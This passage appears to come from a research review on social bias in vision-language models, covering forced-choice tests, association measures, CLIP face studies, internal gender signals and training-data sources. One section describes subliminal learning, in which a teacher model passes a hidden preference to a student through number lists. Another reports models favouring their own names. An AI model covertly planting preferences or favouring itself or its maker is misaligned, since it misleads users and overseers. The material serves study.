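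Such a model may have no preference, or the test may have failed to measure one. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the values of text models, favours the view that the model is indifferent and uses "A" as a placeholder. The results for blank options in RandomBench fit this view. But when Won and colleagues let DeepSeek reason before answering, it repeated the letter on only 22 per cent of dilemmas and often chose one side firmly. Won and colleagues do not treat these answers as the model's true values, but the answers show that an even average is not reliable evidence of indifference.

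Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model gives the same letter in both orders. In their design, a model that answered by coin toss would do so on about 34 per cent of questions. The same measure would help interpret the face experiments by Lehr and colleagues. When the faces were most similar, GPT-4o split its hiring and investment choices nearly evenly, which could mean that it guessed or that it always named the face in one position.

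Counterbalancing also cannot stop the other options from influencing the choice. Chang and colleagues asked five open models to choose the best of three images, then added a fourth that the same model had judged worse than the top two. In 34 to 46 per cent of sets, the winner depended on which of fifty worse images they added. When they instead used fifty near-identical copies of one worse image, the winner depended on which copy they added in 9 to 18 per cent of sets. For the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, averaging over positions did not reduce the difference between the two percentages. A test that shows people from five racial groups together could therefore rank them differently from a test that shows two at a time.

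### When parts of a picture compete

One RandomBench question shows a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" across it. The instruction is "Name the animal you see". Six of the seven models answered "dog" in every trial. Zheng and colleagues call this the benchmark's strongest evidence of "cross-modal hijacking", in which a printed word overrides the picture. Those six models did follow the word, but they were told to name the animal, not to pick one at random. Since the animal is a cat, "dog" is a wrong answer rather than a preference between equivalent options.

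In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts on a much larger scale. They combined photographs of different objects into single pictures, for example with a different object in each half, or printed the name of one object over a photograph of another. The model chose the best description from 16 options. They scored each part of the picture, or cue, by its share of the answers that named any object present. They also collected ten human answers for every picture, from 54,122 people in total.

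The table gives the share of answers, in per cent, that followed each cue:

| Cue | People | Gemma-4-12B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, not right | 51.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 53.3 |
| Top, not bottom | 50.5 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 62.3 |
| Foreground, not background | 59.5 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.9 |
| Coarse shapes, not fine detail | 79.5 | 44.1 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Pictured object, not printed word | 67.5 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 88.0 |

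People hardly favoured either side of a picture, but Gemma strongly favoured the left and the top, and InternVL favoured the bottom. No single correction would therefore work for every model. People were also much more likely than any model to name the object whose coarse shapes they saw.

All the models in the table named the pictured object more often than the printed word, unlike the models that were given the cat drawing. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the object in 29.4 per cent of cases and the largest in 96.5 per cent. The cat result comes from one simple drawing, so it doesn't show that vision-language models generally choose printed words over pictures.

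The program always took each model's most likely answer, so these rates could exaggerate slight preferences. Gavrikov and colleagues checked the probabilities and found that the models usually gave one cue most of the probability for any single picture. An overall rate near 50 per cent can therefore come from strong preferences for one cue in some pictures and for the other cue in the rest.

Instructions can override some of these preferences. When asked about the left half of the picture, all four models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested this way named the object there at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Instructions worked much less well for foreground and background, and hardly at all for colours.

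### Products, houses and job candidates

After removing the effects of letter and position, Kim and colleagues could study how the products themselves affected the models' choices. The three commercial models' preferences stayed nearly the same when the camera angle, letters or wording changed. These preferences correlated only moderately (0.56 to 0.60) with the models' preferences when they chose from a written list of the same products, so the pictures of the packs influenced the choices.

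The models could read the price tags, but prices had little effect on their choices when the prompt described an ordinary shopper. When it described a shopper "on a tight budget", a price rise of 1 per cent reduced a product's chances of being chosen by about 2.3 to 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. In studies of real brands, the same price rise reduces sales by an average of 2.6 per cent.

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) examined how much presentation affects choices among products, houses, hotels and job candidates. They took 100 pictures from each category and had an image model make every picture more appealing while keeping the main subject the same. Another model's comparisons guided further rounds of editing. Nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then chose between different versions, with each pair shown in both orders.

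The first round of editing made the models roughly 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to choose a picture, and later rounds often added more. People shared the models' preference for the edited pictures. In experiments with 154 participants, they chose the originals in about 30 per cent of comparisons and the final versions in 62 to 68 per cent.

Many edits changed the option itself as well as its presentation. Houses gained patios and pools, and hotels gained marble tables and velvet armchairs. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can make an option more useful, so choosing it may be reasonable. The edited job candidates wore suits, smiled and appeared in offices. A suit is poor evidence of ability, but these edits changed so many things at once that we can't tell from the overall result which changes mattered.

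The candidates were also the hardest to keep recognizable. Cherep and colleagues asked people to match each original picture with its final version. Two participants judged every pair, and both failed on 11 of the 400. Ten of those 11 pictures showed people, although two of the computer-generated candidates already looked alike in the originals.

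## Do a model's internal representations match its answers?

The tests so far score what a model writes or picks. A model that describes an obscured florist as "the person" may still represent the florist as male or female in the numbers it computes while producing that description. This matters because some search and ranking software uses those numbers directly instead of a written answer. Researchers can measure internal associations in open models, whose developers publish the parameters, but they then have to show that these associations affect the answers.

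### The Word Embedding Association Test

The standard measure comes from research on word embeddings. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) adapted the human Implicit Association Test to GloVe, a set of word embeddings computed from web text, by replacing reaction time with cosine similarity. If people respond faster to a pair of words, the embeddings of those words should point in more similar directions.

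The test uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. X might contain jobs stereotyped as male and Y jobs stereotyped as female, while A contains male words such as "man" and B female words such as "woman". The association of a target word w is its average similarity to A minus its average similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The test statistic S and the effect size d compare the two target sets:

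S = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

d = [mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B)] / SD of s over all target words

Here is an example with invented similarities:

| Target word | Set | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | X | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.08 |
| mechanic | X | 0.28 | 0.18 | +0.10 |
| pilot | X | 0.26 | 0.24 | +0.02 |
| nurse | Y | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
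| florist | Y | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| librarian | Y | 0.25 | 0.21 | +0.04 |

The scores in X add up to 0.20 and those in Y to −0.12, so S is 0.32. The two means differ by 0.107 and the standard deviation of all six scores is 0.079, which gives an effect size of 1.36.

A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a gap. The researcher divides the six words into two groups of three in every possible way, 20 in all, and calculates S for each. Only one division, which swaps "pilot" and "librarian", gives a larger S (0.36) than the real one, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Statisticians usually count the real division as well, which makes it 0.10, but six words are too few for a firm result either way.

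A large effect size (d can't exceed 2) shows that the two sets separate cleanly, not that their scores are far apart. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.36, because the standard deviation would shrink too. Adding 0.20 to every score wouldn't change d either, although all six jobs would then lean male. The test therefore can't detect a general lean towards men, which is the main pattern in the guesses about obscured workers.

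Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human result they tried. The effect size was 1.50 for associating flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, 1.41 for associating European American and African American names with the same words, and 1.81 for associating male and female names with career and family. They warn against comparing these values with human scores, because the "subjects" of their test are words. In a related test, the gender associations of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs. The same numbers in an embedding can therefore reflect both accurate employment statistics and a stereotype.

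According to *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) adds that the test can confirm a particular stereotype but cannot prove that a model has none.

### From words to pictures

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) kept the formulas but replaced each word with pictures. Sunsets, for example, stood for "pleasant" and morgues for "unpleasant". They tested two image models, iGPT and SimCLRv2, which had learned from 1.2 million web images without captions or labels, so any association had to come from the images.

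The researchers repeated 15 tests used on people with two models, and in eight of them at least one model showed a significant association, defined as a p-value below 0.1. If neither model had any associations and their results were independent, about three of the 15 tests would still have met this threshold. Eight is well above that, but a few of the eight could be chance findings. The association between men and career was among the more secure, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74 and p-values below 0.01. Both models also associated White people with tools and Black people with weapons.

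The comparison of White and Black faces with pleasant and unpleasant pictures produced no significant result, and the effect sizes (−0.62 and −0.57) were in the opposite direction from the human pattern. The test used only six faces per group, and Steed and Caliskan don't treat the result as evidence that the models are unbiased.

iGPT associated lighter skin with pleasant pictures, with an effect size of 1.26, but this score could partly reflect brightness, a problem that tests using words don't have. iGPT learns by predicting pixels, and a pleasant picture such as a sunset is brighter than an unpleasant one such as a morgue. Steed and Caliskan selected pictures to limit differences in lighting and colour, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *A study on the distribution of social biases* (2022) later ran 39 of these tests on a wider range of image models that had also learned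 without labels.

Models that answer questions allow a version without embeddings. Ruggeri and Nozza (2023), in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models*, introduced the Vision-Language Association Test, which replaces cosine similarity with the probability that a model says "yes". For a photograph x and questions about two concepts, such as "Does this person like algebra?" and "Does this person enjoy sculpture?", the association is

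s(x, A, B) = mean P(yes | a, x) − mean P(yes | b, x)

Ruggeri and Nozza averaged this over the photographs of each group, took the absolute value, and then averaged the results over groups and pairs of concepts. Of the four models they tested, all small by today's standards, BLIP scored highest at 51.5 per cent and NLX-GPT lowest at 6.2 per cent.

These totals are weak evidence of bias, because the formula never subtracts one group's result from another's. A model that answers "yes" to every question about family and "no" to every question about careers, whoever is in the picture, treats everyone alike but scores 100 per cent on that pair of concepts. BLIP scored 51.5 whether Ruggeri and Nozza grouped the photographs by gender, ethnicity or age, and NLX-GPT scored 6.2 all three times. The formula gives identical scores like these when a model's answers favour the same concept for every group,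 so much of BLIP's 51.5 probably comes from a preference for certain questions.

The comparisons between groups are more informative. On average the models linked men with careers and women with family, but they also linked men with the arts and women with mathematics, against the stereotype. Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025) later introduced *VIGNETTE*, a much larger question-answering benchmark with more than 30 million images. It places people in everyday contexts and includes questions about decisions as well as traits.

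### CLIP and photographs of faces

With CLIP, a researcher can compare a face directly with a caption such as "a photo of a terrorist". Hamidieh and colleagues did this in 2024 with FairFace, which contains 108,501 face photographs balanced by gender and seven racial groups. Their association score, a one-group version of the effect size, is the group's average similarity to a caption minus everyone else's average, divided by the standard deviation across all the pictures.

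In OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on public data, Middle Eastern people had a score of 1.05 for "terrorist". Among words for behaviour, "bossy" scored highest for women and "ambitious" scored highest for men. Hamidieh and colleagues also retrieved the 100 best-matching photographs for each caption. For "homemaker", more than half showed Indian women, compared with about seven expected if all groups were equally likely.

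Retrieval can turn a moderate difference in average similarity into a very lopsided result, because the top 100 are only about 0.1 per cent of the collection. Suppose similarities are normally distributed and one group's average is one standard deviation above that of the others. Above a cut-off three standard deviations over the others' average, members of that group are about 17 times as common as the others, adjusting for group size. If the averages differ by only a quarter of a standard deviation, they are still more than twice as common.

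Hamidieh and colleagues compared four versions of CLIP, including one that other researchers had modified to reduce gender bias. The modified version had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that removing one bias can increase another. However, the modified version and the original CLIP in their study also have different image encoders, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the modification.

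They also reasoned that any association must come from the model, because the photographs show nothing but a face. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, found a gap in this argument, since faces also differ in expression, lighting and pose. They used 18,000 artificial faces in which each feature varied separately. They generated 100 starting faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (male or female). They then made 30 variants of each version, which differed in age, smile, lighting or pose.

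The score is the similarity between a face and a caption such as "a photo of a friendly person", minus the face's similarity to the same caption without the adjective ("a photo of a person"). The subtraction is necessary because CLIP matched even the plain caption to some groups better than others. Similarity to the plain caption was highest for Asian women and lowest for Black men.

Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age, so differences in smiling or lighting could distort a comparison between ordinary photographs. The study also found that Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling most broadly.

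Several age trends disappeared when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis with FairFace and another collection of real photographs. They think uncontrolled differences between the real photographs hid the trends. The image generator could instead have created the trends, for example by drawing older Black women in a particular way. Human raters judged the edits equally successful for all groups, which makes this less likely, but nobody has seen the trends in real photographs.

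Both studies tested CLIP models from 2021 to 2022. In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) again compared faces with phrases about jobs and everyday activities. They added a margin of error for every score and swapped the gender labels to estimate how large a score would be without any real gender difference. Such associations remain relevant to newer systems because models like LLaVA use CLIP's image encoder.

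### Obscured workers: neutral descriptions and male guesses

Contrastive encoders produce embeddings but no answers to compare them with, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for contradictions between the two in models that generate text. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 pictures of workers in 15 occupations, all faceless or obscured, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. They showed the remaining pictures to two versions of Qwen, to LLaVA 1.6 and to InternVL2.5.

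When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA did so more often and usually chose male, for example for 80 per cent of delivery drivers and 57 per cent of cleaners. When the researchers demanded a one-word guess, all four models called most of the workers male. The table gives the share of male guesses in per cent:

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA 1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
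|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Florist | 66 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Librarian | 85 | 63 | 52 | 78 | 77 |
| Cleaner | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
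| Makeup artist | 98 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

Job stereotypes explain only part of this. Makeup artists and nurses got the most female guesses, but all four models guessed "female" more often for pilots than for hairdressers. Something in these pictures must also have contributed.

The figures may look male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite evidence that an OpenAI image generator, asked for "a human", mostly draws men. If Gemini also drew mostly men but hid their faces, the build or posture of the figures could justify some of the male guesses. A single annotator might miss such cues, so having many people guess each figure's gender would help.

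The researchers repeated the test with real photographs, ten of construction workers and ten of medical staff in scrubs, and obtained similar results from Qwen2-VL. But construction workers are mostly men, and the model had already called most nurses female. The photographs therefore don't test the model's more surprising guesses, which were about florists, hairdressers and babysitters.

### Scoring the inside of a picture

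To see what the models represented before they answered, Marin-Llobet and colleagues devised the Latent Association Leaning Score. It works as follows.

1. They make two lists of words, one male ("man", "father", "he") and one female ("woman", "mother", "she"), and compute the model's embedding of each word.
2. They run a picture through the model, stop at a chosen layer and take the list of numbers for each visual token.
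3. A published method called LatentLens converts these numbers into the space of the text embeddings, so that a patch of the picture can be compared with words.
4. For each patch, they find the 20 closest words from the lists. Each female word counts as +1 and each male word as −1, and the average is the patch's score. With 14 female and 6 male words, it would be +0.4.
5. They average the 5 per cent of patches with the strongest scores, male or female, to get a score for the picture.

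A positive result means the model's representation of the picture leans female at that layer, and a negative result means it leans male. The method needs no training, and repeating it at every layer shows how the lean changes as the model processes the picture and produces its answer.

Several checks support the score. For a kitchen scene without people, the score was near zero. It shifted toward male when the researchers added a man and toward female when they added a woman. Ten pictures without people had an average score of +0.001. Shuffling the male and female labels on the words removed 98 per cent of the signal, which suggests that the score depends on which words are labelled male or female, not on a general property of the embeddings.

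The shuffling doesn't show why a patch lies near female words. Pictures of babysitters and preschool teachers might contain children or toys, whose patches could lie close to "mother", "girls" and "daughters" regardless of the adult's gender. Empty scenes score near zero, which counts against this explanation. Pictures of classrooms and flower shops with the worker removed would test it directly.

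To check the new score independently, Marin-Llobet and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the model's internal numbers. The probe learned from 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible and classified such pictures correctly about 95 per cent of the time. On the obscured workers, its estimates correlated with the score at 0.52, so the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance (0.52 squared is 0.27). The reported p-value of 0.003 corresponds to a sample of only about 30 pictures. Part of the gap between the measures is expected, because the probe learned from faces and bodies that the obscured pictures lack. Still, the score and the probe would often classify a single picture differently.

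The clothing test changed only one colour in the picture. A pink hat cut a construction worker's male score roughly in half, and pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones. This is good evidence that the score responds to cultural signs of gender. It is less clear whether the test reveals a bias, because pink clothing is some evidence that the wearer is a woman. Marin-Llobet and colleagues leave open whether a model that has learned this should be called biased or merely faithful to its data.

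### Does the model suppress a female association?

The occupations followed three patterns across the layers. Firefighters and construction workers leaned male throughout. Nurses and makeup artists leaned female throughout, most strongly about three-quarters of the way through the layers and somewhat less afterwards. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers also leaned female in the middle layers, but less strongly. Their scores then dropped sharply, in some cases to the male side, and the models mostly answered "male". No occupation leaned male internally but produced mostly female answers.

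Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the later layers preserve the male signal and suppress the female one. The female signal also declined, though less sharply, in a version of Qwen2-VL without alignment training. When the researchers gave the model a job title without a picture, the female signal grew towards the final layers.

There is fairly good evidence that the middle layers contain a female association, but the evidence for suppression is weaker because three simpler explanations fit the same curves.

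A female signal that fades from the visual tokens near the last layer may already have reached the end of the prompt, where the model computes its answer. The visual tokens affect that answer only while later tokens can still draw information from them, and nothing uses their values after the last layer. The signal's disappearance therefore doesn't explain the answer "male".

The conversion into word space could also drift in the late layers, pulling every picture somewhat towards male words. That would make male scores stronger and female scores lower, which matches the results. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much their curves depend on the conversion. A layer-by-layer run on pictures without people would reveal such a drift.

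Finally, a model may not switch from "male" to "female" at a score of zero. Nurses and makeup artists, the occupations with the strongest female scores, got the most female answers, while those with weaker female scores got mostly male ones. A model that outputs "female" only when the female signal is strong would produce this result without filtering anything. Its male default would still treat women unfairly, but it would come from the threshold rather than a late layer.

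### Changing the signal

Two experiments in the appendix tested whether the internal signal affects the guess. Marin-Llobet and colleagues took the average embedding of the female words, subtracted that of the male words and scaled the result to length 1 to obtain a gender direction, d. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, where the female signal peaks, they removed this direction from the numbers h of every visual token:

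h → h − (h·d) d

The model then continued as usual. Female guesses fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses, from 60 to 40 for preschool teachers, from 50 to 40 for librarians and from 45 to 30 for pilots. They stayed at zero for firefighters. Each occupation had 20 pictures, so the drop is seven pictures for nurses and only two for librarians.

These results show that the signal in the middle layers contributes to the answers. Complete suppression of this signal is unlikely, because removing a signal that never reached the answers would not have changed them.

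Removing numbers from a network can also damage it, and a damaged model might default to "male". The researchers addressed this in a second experiment. They built another gender direction from pictures of visibly male and female people and added it to the middle layers for three occupations that the models usually called male. As they increased its strength, Qwen2-VL's female guesses rose from about 22 to 100 per cent, and LLaVA's reached about 97 per cent. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect.

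Adding the direction in late layers didn't change the answers either. This may be because the model has already used the visual tokens by then, but activations in late layers are also several times larger, so the same addition changes them proportionally less. As with the expertise direction of Fuentes and Mueller, a strong artificial addition doesn't show how much the ordinary signal contributes.

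All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the removal experiment covers only one of them. The leading commercial models are much larger, and the pattern may not extend to them.

### Where in the model does the bias arise?

Other researchers have tried to find the part of a model that produces a bias. Many use causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to gender bias in text models. The researcher changes something about the input, such as a person's gender, and records how the answer changes, which is the total effect. The researcher then keeps the original input but sets one internal component to the state it would have with the changed input. The resulting change in the answer is the indirect effect, meaning the effect that passes through that component.

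Studies disagree about which part of a vision-language model contributes most to bias. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that the image module contributed more to gender bias than the text module or the module that combines the two. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the greatest sensitivity in the language layers. In the smaller LLaVA 1.5, the share of the effect attributed to a language layer rose from 33 per cent at the first layer to 65 per cent at the last.

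Weng and colleagues removed information about gender from the input picture or text, while Zhao and colleagues kept the picture the same and changed one word in the question, for example from "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" to "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" The effect of changing a word should pass mainly through the language layers.

Zhao and colleagues mostly traced how a model compares a gender word with a picture, rather than bias. One question names the person's actual gender and the other names the opposite, so a model that always recognized gender correctly would answer "yes" and then "no" and show a very large total effect.

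The study's figures for the image encoder are also puzzling. LLaVA 1.5 encodes the picture before combining it with the question, so the encoder's internal values should be the same for both questions, and swapping them should have no effect. Yet the study attributes about a third of the effect to every encoder layer it lists for the smaller model. Without an explanation, the percentages are hard to interpret.

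Zhao and colleagues also tested whether their map helps to reduce bias. They intervened at six layers of LLaVA 1.5 and compared the drop in their bias score with each layer's indirect effect. The correlation was 0.33, which can't be distinguished from zero with only six layers. Intervening at the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely lowered the bias score, while intervening at image encoder layers with small indirect effects lowered it a lot. They warn against using such a map to choose where to intervene.

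An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, looked for individual features instead of layers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's list of numbers as a list eight times as long in which most entries are zero. It learns to rebuild the original list from the few nonzero entries, which often correspond to recognisable features. They searched for entries active for at least 90 per cent of the faces in one group but not in any other. They set these "social neurons" to zero, rebuilt the model's list from the remaining entries and blended the result with the original.

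They measured the effect on CLIP by retrieving the 1,000 best matches for neutral captions about jobs, traits and activities. Their measure, Max Skew, is based on the logarithm of the most over-represented group's share divided by its fair share, here multiplied by 100. Modifying the text side of one CLIP model lowered Max Skew for jobs from 33.5 to 16.2. If every caption were equally skewed, the more common gender's share would have fallen from about 70 to 59 per cent.

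The method did not always help. In a larger CLIP model, modifying the text side raised the skew for activities from 23.2 to 26.9, while modifying the image side lowered it to 17.2. For InternVL2, which writes answers, An and colleagues counted how often the rate of "yes" answers differed significantly between photographs of men and women. Switching off the social neurons reduced this count by 40 to 50 per cent and left scores on general tests about the same. These neurons therefore contribute to the answers, but roughly half of the significant differences must come from elsewhere or from the part of the signal that was left in place.

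## Where do these preferences come from, and do training and reasoning remove them?

Switching off features in a finished model can show that the model uses them, but not how it acquired them. To learn that, researchers look at the training data. Most makers of commercial models keep theirs secret, so researchers study versions of CLIP trained on public data, mainly LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and the larger LAION-2B.

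### Stereotypes in the captions

Hamidieh and colleagues took jobs that CLIP associated with one gender and searched LAION-400M for captions containing both the job title and a gendered pronoun. The pronoun was female in 72 per cent of these captions for maids, 69 per cent for nurses and 26 per cent for chief executives. The data therefore contain the stereotypes, although the captions about nurses are less skewed towards women than the American workforce, where 87 per cent of nurses are women.

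This search covered only jobs for which CLIP already showed a stereotype, so it could not show whether balanced captions lead to balanced associations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested the link much more widely. The researchers trained classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the pictures. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of pictures showing women, counting only pictures that showed just men or just women. They then measured how much closer CLIP places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

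The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Squaring these figures gives roughly 0.57 to 0.71, which is why Girrbach and colleagues say that the data predict 60 to 70 per cent of CLIP's gender bias. That percentage covers only differences in bias between words. If CLIP placed every word somewhat closer to men, the correlation would stay the same, so the correlation can't explain the general lean towards "male" in the guesses about obscured workers. The make-up of the collection might help explain that lean, since 42 per cent of the labelled people are men and 35 per cent are women, and a forced choice can magnify this modest gap.

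The classifier sometimes guessed gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. If those guesses followed stereotypes, they would overstate how closely the data match the model. This is probably a small problem, because in a check of 648 pictures the classifier never confused men with women. It disagreed with human annotators only on pictures that the annotators considered unclear or mixed.

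The data contain large racial imbalances, but their effect on models is less certain. Middle Eastern people appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the collection would suggest, and Black people about one and a half times as often. This fits OpenCLIP's association of Middle Eastern faces with "terrorist". But a caption describes a whole picture, so the person shown may be a victim or a police officer. Girrbach and colleagues tried to predict racial bias in models from the data, but the results were inconclusive because too few captions paired the test words with people who were not White.

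Even the strong result for gender is a correlation. To show that the captions cause the bias, someone would have to train one CLIP model on the original collection and another on a rebalanced version, and compare them.

### Larger collections and impressions of faces

A model could learn a gender stereotype from captions about nurses, but few captions link the shape of a person's jaw to looking trustworthy. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, examined whether CLIP models learn such impressions anyway. They used 1,004 computer-generated faces, each rated by at least 30 people on 34 attributes. For each face, they subtracted its similarity to one caption, such as "a photo of someone who is shy", from its similarity to the opposite caption. They then calculated the rank correlation between these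 differences and the human ratings.

Their most useful comparison covers 27 models, which combine three model sizes, three collections and three lengths of training. The table gives the average correlation for some of the attributes:

| Attribute | 80 million pictures | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
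| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

Impressions of trustworthiness emerged only with the largest collection, LAION-2B, as Wolfe and colleagues conclude for invisible traits in general, but impressions of who looks smart had already appeared at 400 million pictures and grew no stronger after that. The rise from −0.06 to 0.36 for trustworthiness between the 80-million collection and LAION-2B is the better evidence that size matters, because the first is a subset of the second, whereas the 400-million collection differs from LAION-2B in more than size. Neither the number of parameters nor the length of training had a significant effect, which suggests that the variety of pictures matters more than how often a model is trained on them.

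How much people agree about an attribute predicted the correlations even better than the size of the collection did. Across the 34 attributes, human agreement correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with how closely the models matched people. Part of this is arithmetic, because when raters disagree, their average contains more noise, which no model can match. If only half the variation in the average ratings were consistent, even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). This noise can't explain the effect of size, because Wolfe and colleagues compared all the models with the same ratings.

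Lehr and colleagues think GPT-4o and its successors most likely learned their face preferences from descriptions of people written by people with the same bias. They consider labelled faces from psychological research a less likely source. The models could also have learned the preferences from ordinary captions. If people caption photographs of certain faces more warmly than others, a model can learn to associate those faces with warmer language, even if no text states the link. The CLIP results show that this can happen, but GPT-4o's training data are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it did.

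### How a preference can pass through unrelated numbers

Developers increasingly train models on the output of other models, which is another possible source of preferences. In text models, a "student" model can acquire a preference from the "teacher" model that generated its training data, even when the data are unrelated to that preference. This effect is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tests for it in models that take images. The experiment on a preference for pandas runs as follows.

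1. The researchers train a copy of a base model on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs, with questions such as "Which image would you keep?" The training answer is always the panda. This copy becomes the biased teacher.
2. A control teacher gets the same pairs and questions, but its training answers name the panda only half the time.
3. Both teachers look at pictures of one to eight coloured shapes. They must count the shapes and write eight random numbers from a range that depends on the count, such as 25 to 49 for three or four shapes.
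4. The researchers keep pictures for which both teachers counted correctly and followed the rules, and select 8,000 of them.
5. They train two fresh copies of the base model on these pictures, one with the biased teacher's numbers and one with the control teacher's. Neither student sees an animal during training.
6. Each student then chooses among photographs of six animals 1,200 times. The difference between the students' panda rates measures the transfer.

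For one picture with four shapes, the biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32, and the control teacher wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32. A person checking the training data would find nothing about pandas in either list.

In the strongest case, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the control student chose the panda 30.5 per cent of the time and the biased student 40.4 per cent. This difference of 9.9 points appeared when the teachers always wrote their most likely numbers, and it fell to 1.6 points when they sampled numbers according to their probabilities. A larger Qwen model showed a difference of 6 points for dolphins with sampled numbers. The students remained nearly perfect at finding a named animal, so the training changed their choices but not their ability to recognise animals.

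Hatami and colleagues explain the transfer through the models' parameters. Let d be the direction, with length 1, in which the first round of training moved the biased teacher away from the base model, and let ε be the distance it moved. If the student's own training moves it by δ, its squared distance from the biased teacher changes by

|δ|² − 2ε (δ·d)

If δ points even slightly along d and the step is small enough, the result is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. Imitating the teacher's numbers can produce such a step because the student and teacher start from the same parameters. In text models, the effect is especially strong when the two share a base model, so preferences may pass less easily between models from different companies.

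The results for faces are much weaker. The teachers learned to prefer portraits with a beard, headwear, opaque glasses, an open mouth or a lot of visible hair. In the smallest model, students of the biased teachers chose the target face 1.3 to 3.5 percentage points more often than the controls did, and most of these differences are within the margin of error.

One of the study's checks suggests that differences of this size can arise by chance. When Hatami and colleagues trained only the panda students' first language layer, the biased student chose the panda 2.6 points less often than the control, a reversal the theory doesn't predict. The margin of error excluded zero, but it reflects only variation between test questions, and two students can also differ because of random variation in training. Only repeating the whole procedure several times would show how large those differences are.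 The panda result is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the face results aren't convincing yet. The researchers also deliberately trained each preference into its teacher, so the experiments don't show that naturally acquired biases spread in this way.

### Does alignment training work topic by topic?

If models absorb preferences from captions and other training data, alignment training has to remove them or keep them out of the answers. Lehr and colleagues argue that it does so only for the topics developers have targeted, mainly race and gender. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4o strongly associated men with male-dominated professions but did not rate male candidates higher when giving hiring advice. In their own experiments, the same model recommended people for jobs on the basis of facial structure.

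The models' preference for their own names also fits this view. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports strong self-preference in about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. But this is weak evidence about what alignment training can do, because a company has less reason to remove a model's preference for the company's own product than a prejudice against its customers.

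The main evidence against this view comes from Chen and colleagues' edited photographs. When asked who earned more, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured men, often White men, about as consistently as models favoured competent-looking faces. Race and gender were therefore not protected from bias in that task. The form of the question may matter as much as the topic, since alignment training may have included open requests for stereotypes and written job applications but few forced choices between pictures.

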